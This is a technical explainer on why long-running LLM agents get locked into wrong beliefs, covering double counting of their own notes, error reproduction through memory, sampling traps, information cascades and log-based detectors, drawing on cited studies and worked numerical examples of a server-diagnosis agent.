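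Above *U*, the agent's error is at least as large as the most it could gain from an answer, so its potential doesn't fall on average. Zou and colleagues call such a region a belief trap and define it as absorbing. They use the theory to justify cutting off training runs when progress stalls.

The proof doesn't establish absorption. It shows that the average potential will not fall in the next step, then applies the same argument to every later step. But the argument requires the potential to be above *U* at each step, and the average not falling doesn't guarantee that a particular run stays above *U*.

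Suppose *U* is 3 and the agent's potential is also 3, which corresponds to a credence of 0.05 in the truth. The next answer has a 90 percent chance of lowering the potential to 1 and a 10 percent chance of raising it to 23. The average potential rises to 3.2, so expected progress is negative, yet nine runs in ten leave the region immediately. The average credence in the truth also rises, from 0.05 to about 0.33. Proving that the region is absorbing would require showing that every possible answer leaves the potential at or above *U*. Without that proof, the region could be absorbing, metastable or easy to leave, and an investigator has to estimate the escape rate from runs.

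The threshold can also be very high. *B* is at least 2 divided by the lowest probability that any possible answer can have. If that probability is 0.1 and *m* is 0.5, *U* is at least 40, which corresponds to a credence in the truth of about 4 in a billion billion or less. An agent may get stuck long before its credence falls that low, but the theorem doesn't cover those cases.

Zou and colleagues found some evidence for the assumption itself. They collected over 150,000 updates from Qwen-2.5 models that were trying to infer a simulated user's film preferences by asking about pairs of films. The models' errors tended to grow with their distance from the truth, with fitted slopes of 0.10 and 0.47 for two model sizes. However, the researchers had to replace the potential with the squared distance between the estimated and true preferences, and Bayes' rule with an approximation. They also chose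 the starting point *U*₀ by looking for where large errors appeared, and they didn't test whether the models ever recover.

### Errors that return through the records

An agent can also double count a conclusion indirectly, through its actions. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction. A stored rule influences what the agent does, the software records what happened, and the agent later infers a new rule from the record. For example, the server agent might follow the rule "restart the database first" after every crash. All its records of successful recoveries then begin with a database restart, and when it reviews them for lessons, it concludes that this is how successful recoveries start. The records are accurate, but they show this pattern because the agent was following the old rule.

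Deleting the first rule may therefore not end the error, because the records remain, along with any rules the agent has already drawn from them. The error may not return, since the agent may never retrieve those records or may read them differently next time. Cloos and colleagues erased Agent 7's claim about stacking blocks by removing every mention of it from the files, which is more thorough than deleting one rule. Doing this reliably requires links from each memory to whatever it later influenced, as the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends.

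Wang and colleagues break the process into three probabilities: that the records under review include one made under a faulty rule, that the new rule is then faulty too, and that the memory keeps it. If these are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, each review has an 18 percent chance of storing a faulty rule in this way. If any of the three is zero, this cannot happen. Anti-Persistence, the memory design they propose, discards rules after each task but keeps the records, so a faulty rule can still have some influence through the records made under it.

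Whether errors spread or die out depends on how many new faulty rules each faulty rule leads to, on average, before it disappears. If the average stays below one, the errors eventually die out. Wang and colleagues don't estimate this average, and it can't be inferred from the 18 percent figure.

The paper's main evidence is an audit of stored rules in six combinations of model and task. The audit flagged a rule if tasks that used it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six combinations, rules were more likely to be flagged if they came from records made under another flagged rule. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on simulated household tasks. But the paper gives no group sizes, and task difficulty could produce the same pattern even if harmful rules don't lead to more harmful rules. If the agent retrieves certain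 rules mainly for hard tasks, both those rules and the new ones drawn from those tasks will look harmful.

A separate experiment tested the first step in the chain by giving an agent deliberately wrong rules. On 30 tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 40 percent of the time with useful rules, 23 percent with no rules and 20 percent with wrong ones. The difference between no rules and wrong rules is about one task. The experiment didn't test whether the agent would infer the wrong rules again from its own records. It is plausible that errors persist because the agent reproduces them, but this evidence doesn't show that happening over many rounds.

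### Tracing a belief to its sources

To check for double counting, the investigator lists the notes that support a belief and finds out what was in the agent's context when it wrote each one. They trace that material back until they reach something the agent didn't write, such as a server log or a message from a person. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) treats two claims as independent only if each leads back to at least one acceptable original source and they share no such source. A note with no traceable source therefore can't serve as independent confirmation.

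Comparing the notes' wording is a poor substitute for these links. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that standard text-similarity measures rate independent news reports of an event as nearly as similar to the original report as rewrites of that report are. Having the agent record sources as it goes works better. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, gives them an evidence ledger with a field for remarks such as "three articles, but all cite the same press release". The agent's step-by-step reasoning isn't carried forward, so a judgement like this is lost unless the agent writes it down.

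The next step is to recalculate the agent's credence from the original evidence. Suppose nine of the server agent's twelve notes come from Monday's crash log and one comes from Thursday's. The other two report that crashes stopped for a few hours after a database restart. Each crash log is three times as likely if the database is at fault as if the network is, and the agent started with even odds. If the agent treats all twelve notes as independent evidence of that strength, its odds that the database is at fault become 3¹² to 1, or about 531,000 to 1.

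The agent restarted the database because of its belief, but the result could still be evidence if it would have been different under the network theory. If a restart brings a few quiet hours whatever the cause, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the notes about restarts don't change the odds. With only the two crash logs counted, the odds are 9 to 1 in favor of the database, a credence of 0.9. One new log that is 20 times more likely under the network theory should now change the agent's mind.

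Separate sources can also share errors. Both crash logs might come from the same faulty monitoring tool. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents with the same model family, document collection or tool may provide much less independent information than their number suggests. For *k* sources with normally distributed errors of equal variance and correlation *r*, Shao and colleagues cite a standard formula for the equivalent number of independent sources:

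*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is ever worth more than 2.

Telling an agent to count each source only once can make its answers worse when the errors in a source's reports are independent. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on four models, using puzzles in which two sources each gave three reports about a hidden yes/no fact. Each report was right 65 percent of the time, and the prompt stated how closely the reports from one source depended on each other. Counting a source once was correct when its reports were exact copies, but when their errors were independent, all three reports should have counted in full. In the independent case, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol were nearly exact without the instruction, and following it almost perfectly made their answers worse. The instruction also made Claude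 Haiku 5.5's answers worse when errors were independent, but it improved them when the reports were copies.

These results suggest that a strong model can weigh related reports well if it knows how they are related. An agent with unsourced notes does not know this. However, *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models checking medical claims could recognise that several publications came from one clinical trial and still give them too much weight. So asking the agent whether its notes share a source is not a sufficient test.

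A more direct test compares two fresh copies of the agent. One sees only the original evidence, and the other also sees the agent's summaries of it. Their answers should be about equally confident. For a numerical estimate, the comparison also gives *w*. Suppose the copy that sees only the raw log gives a 90 percent range of ±10, and the summary states the same range. If the copy that sees both gives ±7, the precision has roughly doubled and *w* is about 1. The test should be repeated several times because single answers are noisy, and the second copy should see the summary as many times as the agent normally does. The raw evidence also has to be complete, because if the agent has deleted a log, its summary may be the only remaining record of that evidence and deserves some weight.

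## Checking whether the agent has stopped meeting contrary evidence

An agent can weigh every observation correctly and still get stuck if its belief determines which observations it makes. *Belief Memory* gives the example of an agent whose calls to a tool, API X, time out several times. The cause may be a temporary limit on the number of calls, but the agent stores "API X failed" and avoids the tool in later sessions. If API X recovers an hour later, the agent won't find out, because only another call would show it. Agent 12, the island agent that gave up on jumping, was in much the same position.

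### The sampling trap

In a *sampling trap*, a low opinion of an option keeps the agent from trying it, so the agent never gets the experience that would correct the opinion. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark, retold in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on any stove again, even a cold one. Denrell and March argue that this process alone can produce what looks like a dislike of risk or change. A learner that repeats whatever worked tends to reject options that at first looked worse than they are.

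Suppose a tool succeeds 80 percent of the time, and an agent abandons it for good if the first two tries both fail, which makes "abandoned" an absorbing state. The chance that both tries fail is 0.2², or 4 percent. With 50 such tools, the agent loses two on average, and the chance that it loses at least one is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87 percent. If the agent instead abandons a tool after any two failures in a row, it eventually abandons every tool it keeps using, after an average of 30 calls to each.

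If a poor tool succeeds on its first two tries, the agent keeps using it and discovers how often it fails, so good luck doesn't cause the same problem. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* proves that the negative bias remains even if the learner tries the seemingly worse option less often instead of abandoning it. Suppose the agent calls the tool with the 80 percent success rate twice, then makes two more calls if both tries failed and eight more otherwise. Its estimate of the success rate averages 79 percent. The paper also shows that most Bayesian learners underestimate such an option, so better updating doesn't remove the bias.

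Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning weakens the bias but makes the learner stay longer with options that really are bad. In the example, requiring three failures instead of two reduces the share of good tools lost from 4 percent to 0.8 percent, but the agent wastes one more call on every broken tool. Occasional retries also help, and a later section covers how frequent they need to be.

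Language models do stop gathering evidence that could correct them. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent delegated 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two peers. One peer was right 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, and the agent saw a running record of both. In 30 runs per model, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to commit to one peer within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and stay with it. Their mistake was settling after so few questions. A wrong choice alone doesn't show this fault, because even after 25 questions each, the worse peer would look better about one time in five. In the paper's larger experiments, telling agents to balance exploring with exploiting often did worse than choosing peers at random, but a formula that gave a bonus to little-tested peers improved results.

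Training can strengthen the habit. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that language models trained on similar choices performed better overall than the untrained model but more often dropped the best option for the rest of a 300-round episode.

Other agents make the opposite mistake and keep using a search tool they judge useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that returned irrelevant paragraphs. The agents called these results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time, yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven models stopped and answered on at most 7 percent of questions. When given a backup search tool, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched to it after the first useless result, but Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17 percent of questions by the fourth action.

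An agent may repeat a failed call partly because the call stays in its context, where the model can copy it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models reproduced a failed call word for word on 19 percent of items after seeing it fail, compared with none before. The wording of the recorded call accounted for 83 percent of the increase in its probability. A note that a tool is broken therefore doesn't prove that the agent has stopped calling it, so the investigator should check the record of calls. Repeated calls aren't necessarily a fair test of the tool, because the agent may be sending the same faulty request each time.

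### When old conclusions outweigh new observations

An agent can also stop learning while it is still looking at evidence. Suppose the server agent starts a fresh session each day, checks that day's logs, and writes down only its conclusion. Each day's logs independently point to the true cause with probability 0.7, so they have a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3. The agent starts with even odds and follows the day's logs if the odds are tied.

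If the first two sessions both write "database", the third starts with odds of (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, in favor of the database. Logs pointing to the network would lower the odds only to 2.3 to 1, so the third session writes "database" whatever its logs show. The fourth session can work this out, so it learns nothing from the third note and starts with the same odds, as does every later session. After 100 days, only the first two of the 100 notes in memory provide evidence about the cause.

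Economists call this an *information cascade*. Banerjee introduced the idea in 1992, as did Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, to explain why people copy one another even when they have information of their own. In their survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues give the chance that a cascade in this simple model settles on the right answer:

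*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

Here *p* is the chance that one person's information points to the right answer. With *p* = 0.7, the cascade is wrong about 16 percent of the time. If the notes recorded the evidence from each session as well as the conclusion, the agent would almost certainly find the true cause eventually.

Unlike double counting, a cascade involves no mistake in reasoning. Each session gives the empty notes no weight, so the credence stays at 0.84 however many notes accumulate. This makes the cascade fragile. If an engineer adds one report that is as informative as a day's logs and points to the network, the odds fall to 2.3 to 1 and the next day's logs can decide the conclusion again. If the agent also counts the 100 notes as independent evidence, its odds become far too high for one report to have this effect.

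Whether a cascade can be overturned without such help depends on how strong a single observation can be. Smith and Sørensen prove in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (1996) that a population can settle permanently on the wrong action if and only if private signals are bounded, meaning there is a limit to how strongly one signal can favour either side. In the server example, one signal can favour a side by at most 7 to 3, which is too weak to overturn odds of 5.4 to 1. If signals are unbounded, one strong enough to overturn a wrong consensus eventually arrives.

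The investigator can therefore ask what the strongest contrary observation in one session would be, and whether the agent still does anything that could produce it. For the server agent, a crash while the database is switched off would be decisive evidence, but only if somebody switches the database off. Even then, strong signals may be too rare to wait for in practice. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that no data can distinguish extremely rare strong signals from ones that never occur. The same problem arises when inferring an escape rate from a log that records no escapes.

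### Three places where correction can fail

When contrary evidence exists and the agent still has a way to reach it, correction takes three steps. The agent's search has to retrieve the evidence, the agent has to open it, and reading it has to change the agent's conclusion. If these are the only way out of a belief, its escape rate per session is

*e* = *r* × *o* × *u*

where *r* is the chance that a session retrieves contrary evidence, *o* is the chance that the agent opens it once retrieved, and *u* is the chance that the agent changes its conclusion after opening it. If any of the three is permanently zero, the belief is absorbing.

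Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured these steps separately in ten models. To keep the models from answering from memory, they generated 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with a question and 19 to 29 very short documents. The agent had one tool that returned up to three titles with snippets and another that opened a document in full. Xiao and Yu kept the question and documents the same and changed only what the agent saw at the start.

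One experiment added a wrong hypothesis to the question, in the form "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" Each world had three documents supporting the wrong answer and three supporting the right one, and the agent could make eight tool calls. The table gives the change in percentage points from the same question without a hypothesis. "Retrieved" and "opened" refer to evidence for the right answer.

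| Model | Accuracy | Retrieved | Opened | Main point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | −55.5 | −55.0 | retrieval |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | −41.0 | −42.5 | retrieval |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | −9.5 | −32.5 | opening |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 | after opening |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 0.0 | −1.5 | after opening |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 0.0 | −1.0 | after opening |
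| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 | 0.0 | +1.5 | no detected effect |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +1.5 | no detected effect |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +0.5 | no detected effect |

Xiao and Yu left out the tenth model, Claude Fable 5, because too many of its responses were missing.

Luna failed partly because its searches focused on the suggested name. The share of its queries containing that name rose from 14 to 79 percent, and because the search tool matched keywords, those queries mostly returned documents about that name. The server agent would have the same problem if it searched its logs for "database error" and read only the results. MiniMax, by contrast, often gave the wrong answer even after opening evidence for the right one. It did so in 45 percent of such trials with the hypothesis, compared with 23 percent without it.

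The hypothesis came from a user, so some models may have been deferring to the user rather than defending a belief. When the agents stated their own guess before searching, accuracy changed by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and the only detected effect was GLM-5's gain of 9.5. This is reassuring about guesses made seconds earlier, but it is weak evidence about how an agent treats a conclusion it has acted on for weeks.

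### Dead ends and first results

Another of Xiao and Yu's experiments is closer to a long-running agent's situation. They filled the agent's context with ten earlier search steps that followed a dead end, then told it to continue. In control trials, the ten steps had the same length and format but led neither towards the answer nor down the dead end. They counted the agent as switching strategy if at least one search returned mostly documents from the productive route.

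Without any history, all nine models tested switched in every trial. After the dead-end history, Qwen3-Next switched in 23.5 percent of trials, compared with 87 percent after the neutral history. Seven other models switched 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points less often after the dead-end history than after the neutral one, and MiniMax showed no effect. The content of the failed work therefore mattered, not just the length of the context.

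Describing the earlier steps as another assistant's work made no detected difference to any model. So giving a stuck agent's notes to a fresh copy of the model is unlikely to help if the copy reads the same record of failed searches.

The order of search results had large effects too. In the third experiment, the first page always held one document supporting the wrong answer, one supporting the right answer and one neutral document. The agent had three tool calls, including the search. Putting the document that supported the wrong answer above the one that supported the right answer raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66.0 points in nine models. Fable 5's result was uncertain because of missing responses. When the researchers put all the relevant documents in the prompt in full, order had no detected effect on nine of the ten models. That version also gave the agents more evidence,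 so the difference isn't due to order alone.

Opus 5 mostly went wrong by not opening the right document. It gave no wrong answers in the 58 trials where it opened that document, but answered wrongly in about 40 percent of the other 142. MiniMax gave the wrong answer 66 percent of the time even after opening the document.

A model that resists one of these pressures may still be affected by another. Opus 5 ignored wrong hypotheses, but it switched strategy 15 points less often after dead ends, and its rate of wrong answers was 26 points higher when the wrong document came first. MiniMax was the only model unaffected by dead ends, but it was the most affected by document order. An investigator should therefore test the agent under the pressure it faces. These sessions lasted at most twelve tool calls, so they can't show whether the effects grow or fade over weeks.

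### Evidence the agent reads but doesn't use

The last of the three steps can fail even when the agent receives a clear observation without searching for it. In the belief inertia described earlier, an agent sees the result of an action but keeps its wrong belief about it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* took 100 such cases and added a correct description of the surroundings to the context. The agents' beliefs became correct, and they completed more tasks. So the agents could reason from the correct belief, but had failed to form it from the observation.

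The paper's remedy makes the agent write down what it expected, compare this with what it observed, and only then update its written belief. This raised the success rates of DeepSeek V3.2, a large model, by 0.7 to 8.0 points on three sets of simulated tasks, with the smallest gains mostly where the agent already reasoned before acting. Small models trained to follow the procedure gained 1.5 to 31.6 points. In the paper's formula, the observation is already in the context when the agent writes its expectation, so the agent could adjust the expectation to fit. Having it write the expectation before acting would be a stricter test.

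Training can also teach a model to rely less on what it observes. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies models trained by reinforcement learning with rewards only for a correct final result. A good question is rewarded only if the agent uses the answer, and the agent can learn to use answers only if it asks good questions, so an agent that does both badly gets no useful training signal for either skill.

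One test of medical diagnosis replaced every patient's answer with "Unknown". This lowered the model's accuracy by 10.75 points before training (from 41.25 to 30.50 percent) but by only 5.50 points after training (from 61.00 to 55.50 percent). A measure of how consistently the model kept to its initial judgment rose from 78.7 to 92.8. Some of the trained model's confidence in its first judgment was justified, because it did better with no answers than the untrained model did with all of them, but it also gained less from the patients' answers.

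Their theorem bounds how fast the two skills can improve when both are poor. Let *I* be how much the agent's questions would teach a perfect Bayesian reasoner, and *C* how much progress towards the truth the agent's own updates make. Ignoring very small terms, one training step changes them by at most

Δ*I* ≤ ηα*C* and Δ*C* ≤ η(β₁*I* + β₂*C*)

where η is the size of the step and the other constants are positive. If *I* and *C* are both close to zero, so is the most that either can gain. The theorem gives a minimum time to escape and doesn't show that escape is impossible, so the locked region may be metastable and not absorbing. It also describes training. A deployed agent whose model no longer changes can't lock itself in this way, but it may have acquired the habit before deployment.

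*Let It Go* describes a related failure, *narrative lock-in*, in which an agent treats a fluent and self-consistent explanation as established fact, which then shapes how it plans and reads later evidence. The researchers tried to trigger this in four models across eight kinds of task, and report from preliminary results that it is reproducible and measurable. They argue that user corrections, separate critics and self-reflection often fail because they may inherit the same false premise. This is plausible for a critic that reads only the agent's own account. If the server agent reports that "the database failed again at 2 a.m.", the critic can check every later step without asking whether the database failed at all. But the paper's results are a weaker basis for choosing a repair than the experiments that measured each step.

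### Choosing the repair

Suppose the server agent's searches return network errors in 80 percent of sessions, the agent opens them in 20 percent of those cases, and it drops the database theory half the time after reading them. The escape rate is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.08 per session, so the agent keeps the theory for 12.5 sessions on average. Perfect retrieval would shorten this only to 10 sessions, while doubling how often the agent opens the errors would shorten it to about 6. The investigator should therefore find out which step fails before changing any of them.

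If the agent's searches never return contrary evidence, it needs different searches. Xiao and Yu found that an instruction to search explicitly for evidence against the leading hypothesis raised retrieval of contrary evidence by 35.0 points for Luna and 39.5 for Sol, and accuracy by 30.0 and 40.0 points respectively. An engineer can also have the agent write queries that don't name its suspected cause, or remove records of failed searches from its context. If the agent has abandoned a tool, the engineer can have it retry the tool regardless of what it believes about the tool.

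If the agent retrieves contrary evidence but doesn't open it, the software can add the full text to the agent's context. For some models, an instruction to look for contrary evidence may be enough. It made Qwen3-Next open such evidence 22.5 points more often and raised its accuracy by 23.0 points. Telling the model to read a source for each candidate barely changed either figure.

Getting the agent to read more is the wrong fix when it already opens contrary evidence and ignores it. When told to look for contrary evidence, MiniMax opened it 7.0 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points although it opened contrary evidence about as often as before, so the instruction probably affected how it used the evidence. These were exploratory tests on a few models, but they show that the three factors in the formula aren't independent, since raising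 *o* can lower *u*.

An agent that reads evidence without using it may need the written comparison of expectation and observation described above, or a reviewer that sees the original evidence but not the agent's explanation. Developers who can retrain the model can also give it extra reward for asking questions that draw out new information and for updating towards the truth. Zou and colleagues did this and raised one model's diagnosis score from 50.5 to 61.3 percent.

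Sometimes the agent interprets the evidence correctly but doesn't act on it, as with the failing search tool. Stating a stopping rule in the prompt worked at most partly. Zhang and colleagues then had the software enforce the rule. Once the agent had judged five results in a row useless, it could only answer. Success with the failing tool rose for every model. For a belief loop, the equivalent rule would reopen the question after the agent had judged a set number of observations to be against its theory. But this rule can't help an agent that has stopped making such observations.

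## Reading warning signs from the agent's logs

Most of the checks so far need extra runs or a close reading of the agent's notes, so they take too long for an agent with hundreds of beliefs. An investigator can first screen those beliefs with passive detectors, which are statistics calculated from the logs the agent already produces.

### Stalled progress

One warning sign is that the agent keeps working on a question without narrowing down the answer. Zou and colleagues, whose theorem on belief traps came up earlier, used this sign to decide when to cut off a training run. Let *d*ₜ be the amount by which the set of answers still open to the agent shrinks at step *t*. Their rule raises an alarm if

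*d*ₜ ≤ *c* for *k* steps in a row

where *c* is the most change that still counts as no progress. In a puzzle about hidden circuits, they counted the circuits consistent with the answers so far and cut the run after three questions that ruled nothing out. Another task, explaining a strange story by asking yes/no questions, has no list of possible answers, so they cut the run after five replies of "unknown" in a row. For the server agent, *d*ₜ could be the number of possible causes it rules out in a day.

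They also give a formula for choosing *k*. Suppose an agent that isn't trapped makes progress of at least ρ at every step, and the measure of progress has a bias of at most *M* and random noise with standard deviation σ. The margin is *a* = ρ − *M* − *c*. The chance of a false alarm in a given stretch of *k* steps stays at or below δ if

*k* *a*² ≥ 2σ² ln(1/δ)

With a margin of 0.2, noise of 0.5 and a permitted error of 1 percent, *k* must be at least 2 × 0.25 × 4.605 / 0.04 = 57.6, which rounds up to 58 steps.

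The formula's window of 58 steps is far longer than necessary because its proof uses a crude limit of 92 percent per step. Under the same assumptions, a single step looks stalled by mistake at most 34.5 percent of the time, so the probability of five in a row is below 0.5 percent. But the 1 percent limit applies to one stretch, and a long log contains many. In 1,000 steps, a window of five could produce about three false alarms, and keeping the chance of any false alarm below 1 percent takes a window of 11. These figures also assume that errors are independent from step to step. A longer window doesn't help if the measure is too low by the same amount all week.

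More seriously, the guarantee assumes there is always progress left to make. Zou and colleagues measure true progress by the fall in −log(credence in the truth). An agent that starts with a credence of 0.2 in the true cause has only 1.6 units to go, so if it gains at least 0.2 per step, it finishes within about eight steps. It could keep up that pace for 58 steps only if it started with a credence of about 1 in 100,000 or lower. Once the agent has an answer, right or wrong, the set stops shrinking and the rule raises an alarm.

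Models trained with the rule usually did better, but this is weak evidence that the rule detects traps. On the circuit puzzle, one training method reached 61.7 percent accuracy without the rule, 69.2 percent with a window of two and 77.8 percent with a window of three. Cutting runs at random, with a 10 percent chance at each step, gave 69.0 percent, so some of the benefit came just from shorter runs.

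On the story task, Zou and colleagues also tried cutting a run short when a question meant nearly the same thing as an earlier one, and this worked as well as counting "unknown" replies. This method is the easiest to use on a deployed agent because it needs only the text of the agent's questions. It misses agents that keep asking new questions about the wrong thing and agents that have stopped asking questions.

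### Belief health

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, look for stalled progress only while a question is still open. In their framework, Progression of States (PoS), the agent maintains a structured record of its surroundings and two lists of gaps, one for what it still has to find out and one for what it still has to do. At each step, the software calculates a health score from the last eight steps:

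health = 1 − *P* × max(*S*, *R*)

*P* is gap persistence, the share of gaps open at the start of the window that stay open throughout. *S* is stagnation, the share of steps without recorded progress. *R* is recurrence, how often the relevant part of the record matches the record from a fixed number of steps earlier. The software looks back one to four steps, using whichever number gives the most matches. It calculates *P* separately for the two lists and uses whichever value gives the lower score. A score of 0.25 or below raises an alarm.

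Multiplying by *P* prevents an alarm when an agent with nothing left to resolve stops changing. Taking the larger of *S* and *R* detects an agent that keeps cycling through the same states even though each step looks like progress.

Suppose the server agent has one open question, the cause of the crashes, and suspects the database's settings, then its version, then its driver, then the settings again. At each step it assigns a confidence of 0.8 to its current suspect and 0.1 to each of the other two. For diagnostic tasks, PoS counts a step as progress when half the total change in confidence exceeds 0.30. Here that figure is (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.7, so every step counts as progress and *S* is 0. But the record always matches the one from three steps earlier, so *R* is 1. The question stays open, so *P* is 1 and the health score is 1 − 1 × 1 = 0.

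After an alarm, PoS checks three classes in order and assigns the case to one of them. In a static case, the whole record has barely changed since the previous step. In a cycle, the record repeats with a period longer than one step, as it does here. In drift, the record changes but the part relevant to the current question doesn't, as when the server agent keeps learning about its disks while the crashes remain unexplained. Luo and colleagues ran a test that closely resembles the server example. An agent was trying to find out whether slow requests came from waiting for a database or from processing inside the service, but its log searches couldn't distinguish the two. PoS classified the case as static at step 22.

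The alarm can miss the same agent if its behavior is less regular. Suppose the agent picks one of the three database theories at random each time, as in the earlier example of an absorbing set. It is just as stuck, but fewer than one window in five scores 0.25 or below, because neither *S* nor *R* is usually high enough.

Closed questions are a larger omission. If no gap is open at the start of the window, PoS sets *P* to 0 and the health score to 1. An agent that has written "database, case closed" therefore gets a perfect score, whatever is causing the crashes. The measure of progress also counts changes in confidence in either direction, so an agent that is becoming more certain of a false theory appears to be making progress.

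Alarms were common in the tests and weren't closely related to accuracy. In 103 cases where agents had to diagnose cloud software failures, PoS raised an alarm in 74 percent of Kimi-K3's runs and 53 percent of GLM-5.3's, yet Kimi-K3 was correct slightly more often (51.5 versus 49.5 percent).

### Predictable changes of mind

A different kind of detector examines how beliefs move. If an agent expects to be more confident tomorrow than it is today, it should already be more confident today. A Bayesian agent's expected change in credence is therefore always zero, which mathematicians call the martingale property. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test for violations by fitting a straight line to many changes of belief:

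Δ*b* = β₀ + *M* *b* + error

Here *b* is the credence before an update, Δ*b* is the change, and the slope *M* is the martingale score. A positive slope means high credences tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. A negative slope suggests the agent overreacts to new information and then has to correct itself.

A small slope can move a credence to 0 or 1 without any evidence if it persists. Suppose *M* is 0.1 and the line crosses zero at a credence of 0.5. Each round then multiplies the distance from 0.5 by 1.1. A credence of 0.6 reaches 1 when 0.1 × 1.1ⁿ = 0.5, which takes about 17 rounds, and a credence of 0.4 falls to 0 in the same time.

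He et al. measured the score in six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, as they reasoned about forecasting questions, posts from a Reddit debate forum and whether to accept research papers. A second model read the reasoning and estimated the credence at each step. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions had a positive slope. The average slope per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for the research papers and 0.103 for the debate forum. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall. In forecasting, predictions were less accurate in setups with scores further from zero.

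Akke and colleagues found the opposite in the study of chemistry and biology experiments described earlier. All five of their models had negative slopes on every dataset they could measure, whether or not the prompt revealed the chemistry. The models' beliefs changed roughly three times as much after the first batch of results as after later ones.

Measurement noise can't explain the conflict. If the judge happens to read a credence as too high, the belief looks high and the next change looks like a fall, so independent noise pushes the slope down. Akke and colleagues remove this bias by using the reading from one step earlier:

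*M* = Cov(Δ*b*ₜ, *b*ₜ₋₁) / Cov(*b*ₜ, *b*ₜ₋₁)

For the simulated Bayesian agent mentioned earlier, this correction changed the slope from −0.035 to 0.002, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their negative slopes are corrected values. He and colleagues made no such correction, so this kind of noise would have made their positive slopes too small. A judge that scores confident prose at the end of an argument as stronger belief could have made them too large.

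The most likely explanation is that the models in the 2025 study reasoned without receiving new evidence, while in the 2026 study every update followed a batch of experimental results. He and colleagues say they didn't test responses to outside evidence in the 2025 study. Reasoning without new evidence might strengthen a model's first opinion, even if the same model overreacts when it receives new data. But the two studies share no models, and they also differ in subject and in how they define a belief, so this explanation remains untested.

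A long-running agent both overreacts to new evidence and grows more certain without any. The server agent might overreact to Monday's crash log, then become more certain each quiet day as it rereads its notes. These effects could cancel out if all the updates are pooled, so the investigator should calculate one slope for steps that brought new outside evidence and another for steps that didn't. Both slopes need data from many claims or many copies of the agent, because in a single short log even a credence that moves up and down at random tends to have a negative slope.

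The martingale score misses two important cases. A credence that rises by 0.02 every round, whatever its level, has a slope of zero because β₀ captures the steady rise, so the investigator should also report β₀. A credence that never moves also has a slope of zero, so a frozen belief gets the same score as a perfect Bayesian.

A second statistic used by Akke and colleagues, excess movement, catches the agent that picks database theories at random. It compares how far beliefs travel with how much uncertainty they remove:

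*Z* = average movement − average fall in uncertainty

Movement is the sum of the squared changes in credence, and uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the squared credences. For a Bayesian agent, movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average. If we treat the server agent's 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 as probabilities, its uncertainty is 0.34, so its total movement from then on should average no more than 0.34. Each switch to another theory adds 0.98 to movement and removes no uncertainty. Eight switches bring the total to 7.84, which a Bayesian agent with well-founded credences would reach less than 5 percent of the time. Like the slope, this statistic is zero for a belief that doesn't move.

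### Runs that become alike

An agent may commit to an answer internally before its notes show it. Mehta and Datta looked for this by comparing repeated runs on the same question, as described earlier. Their measure uses the model's activations at the last token of the fourth step:

similarity = average of cos(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ) over all pairs of runs *i* and *j*

Here *h*ᵢ is the list of activations in run *i*, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The link between high similarity and less variable run lengths came from a scan of 55 combinations of step and layer, but it held after a correction for that search. It also reappeared in two other models and on a second set of questions, with correlations between −0.36 and −0.83.

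A monitor with only three partial runs per question could rank a question with variable runs above one with stable runs 81 percent of the time. That figure appears to come from an easier version of the task, which left out the middle 60 percent of questions. The original correlation was −0.57 on easy questions but disappeared on hard ones (−0.02), where early commitment would probably do the most damage.

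The result most relevant to belief loops comes from an experiment in which Mehta and Datta took runs with the same history up to the third step and added nothing, a neutral filler passage, or an instruction to commit to a strategy. The filler raised the average similarity of the runs' activations from 0.922 to 0.979, yet the runs varied slightly more in length. Shared text is therefore enough to make activations look alike. Copies of a long-running agent share all their notes, so their activations would probably look alike whether or not the copies had settled on anything.

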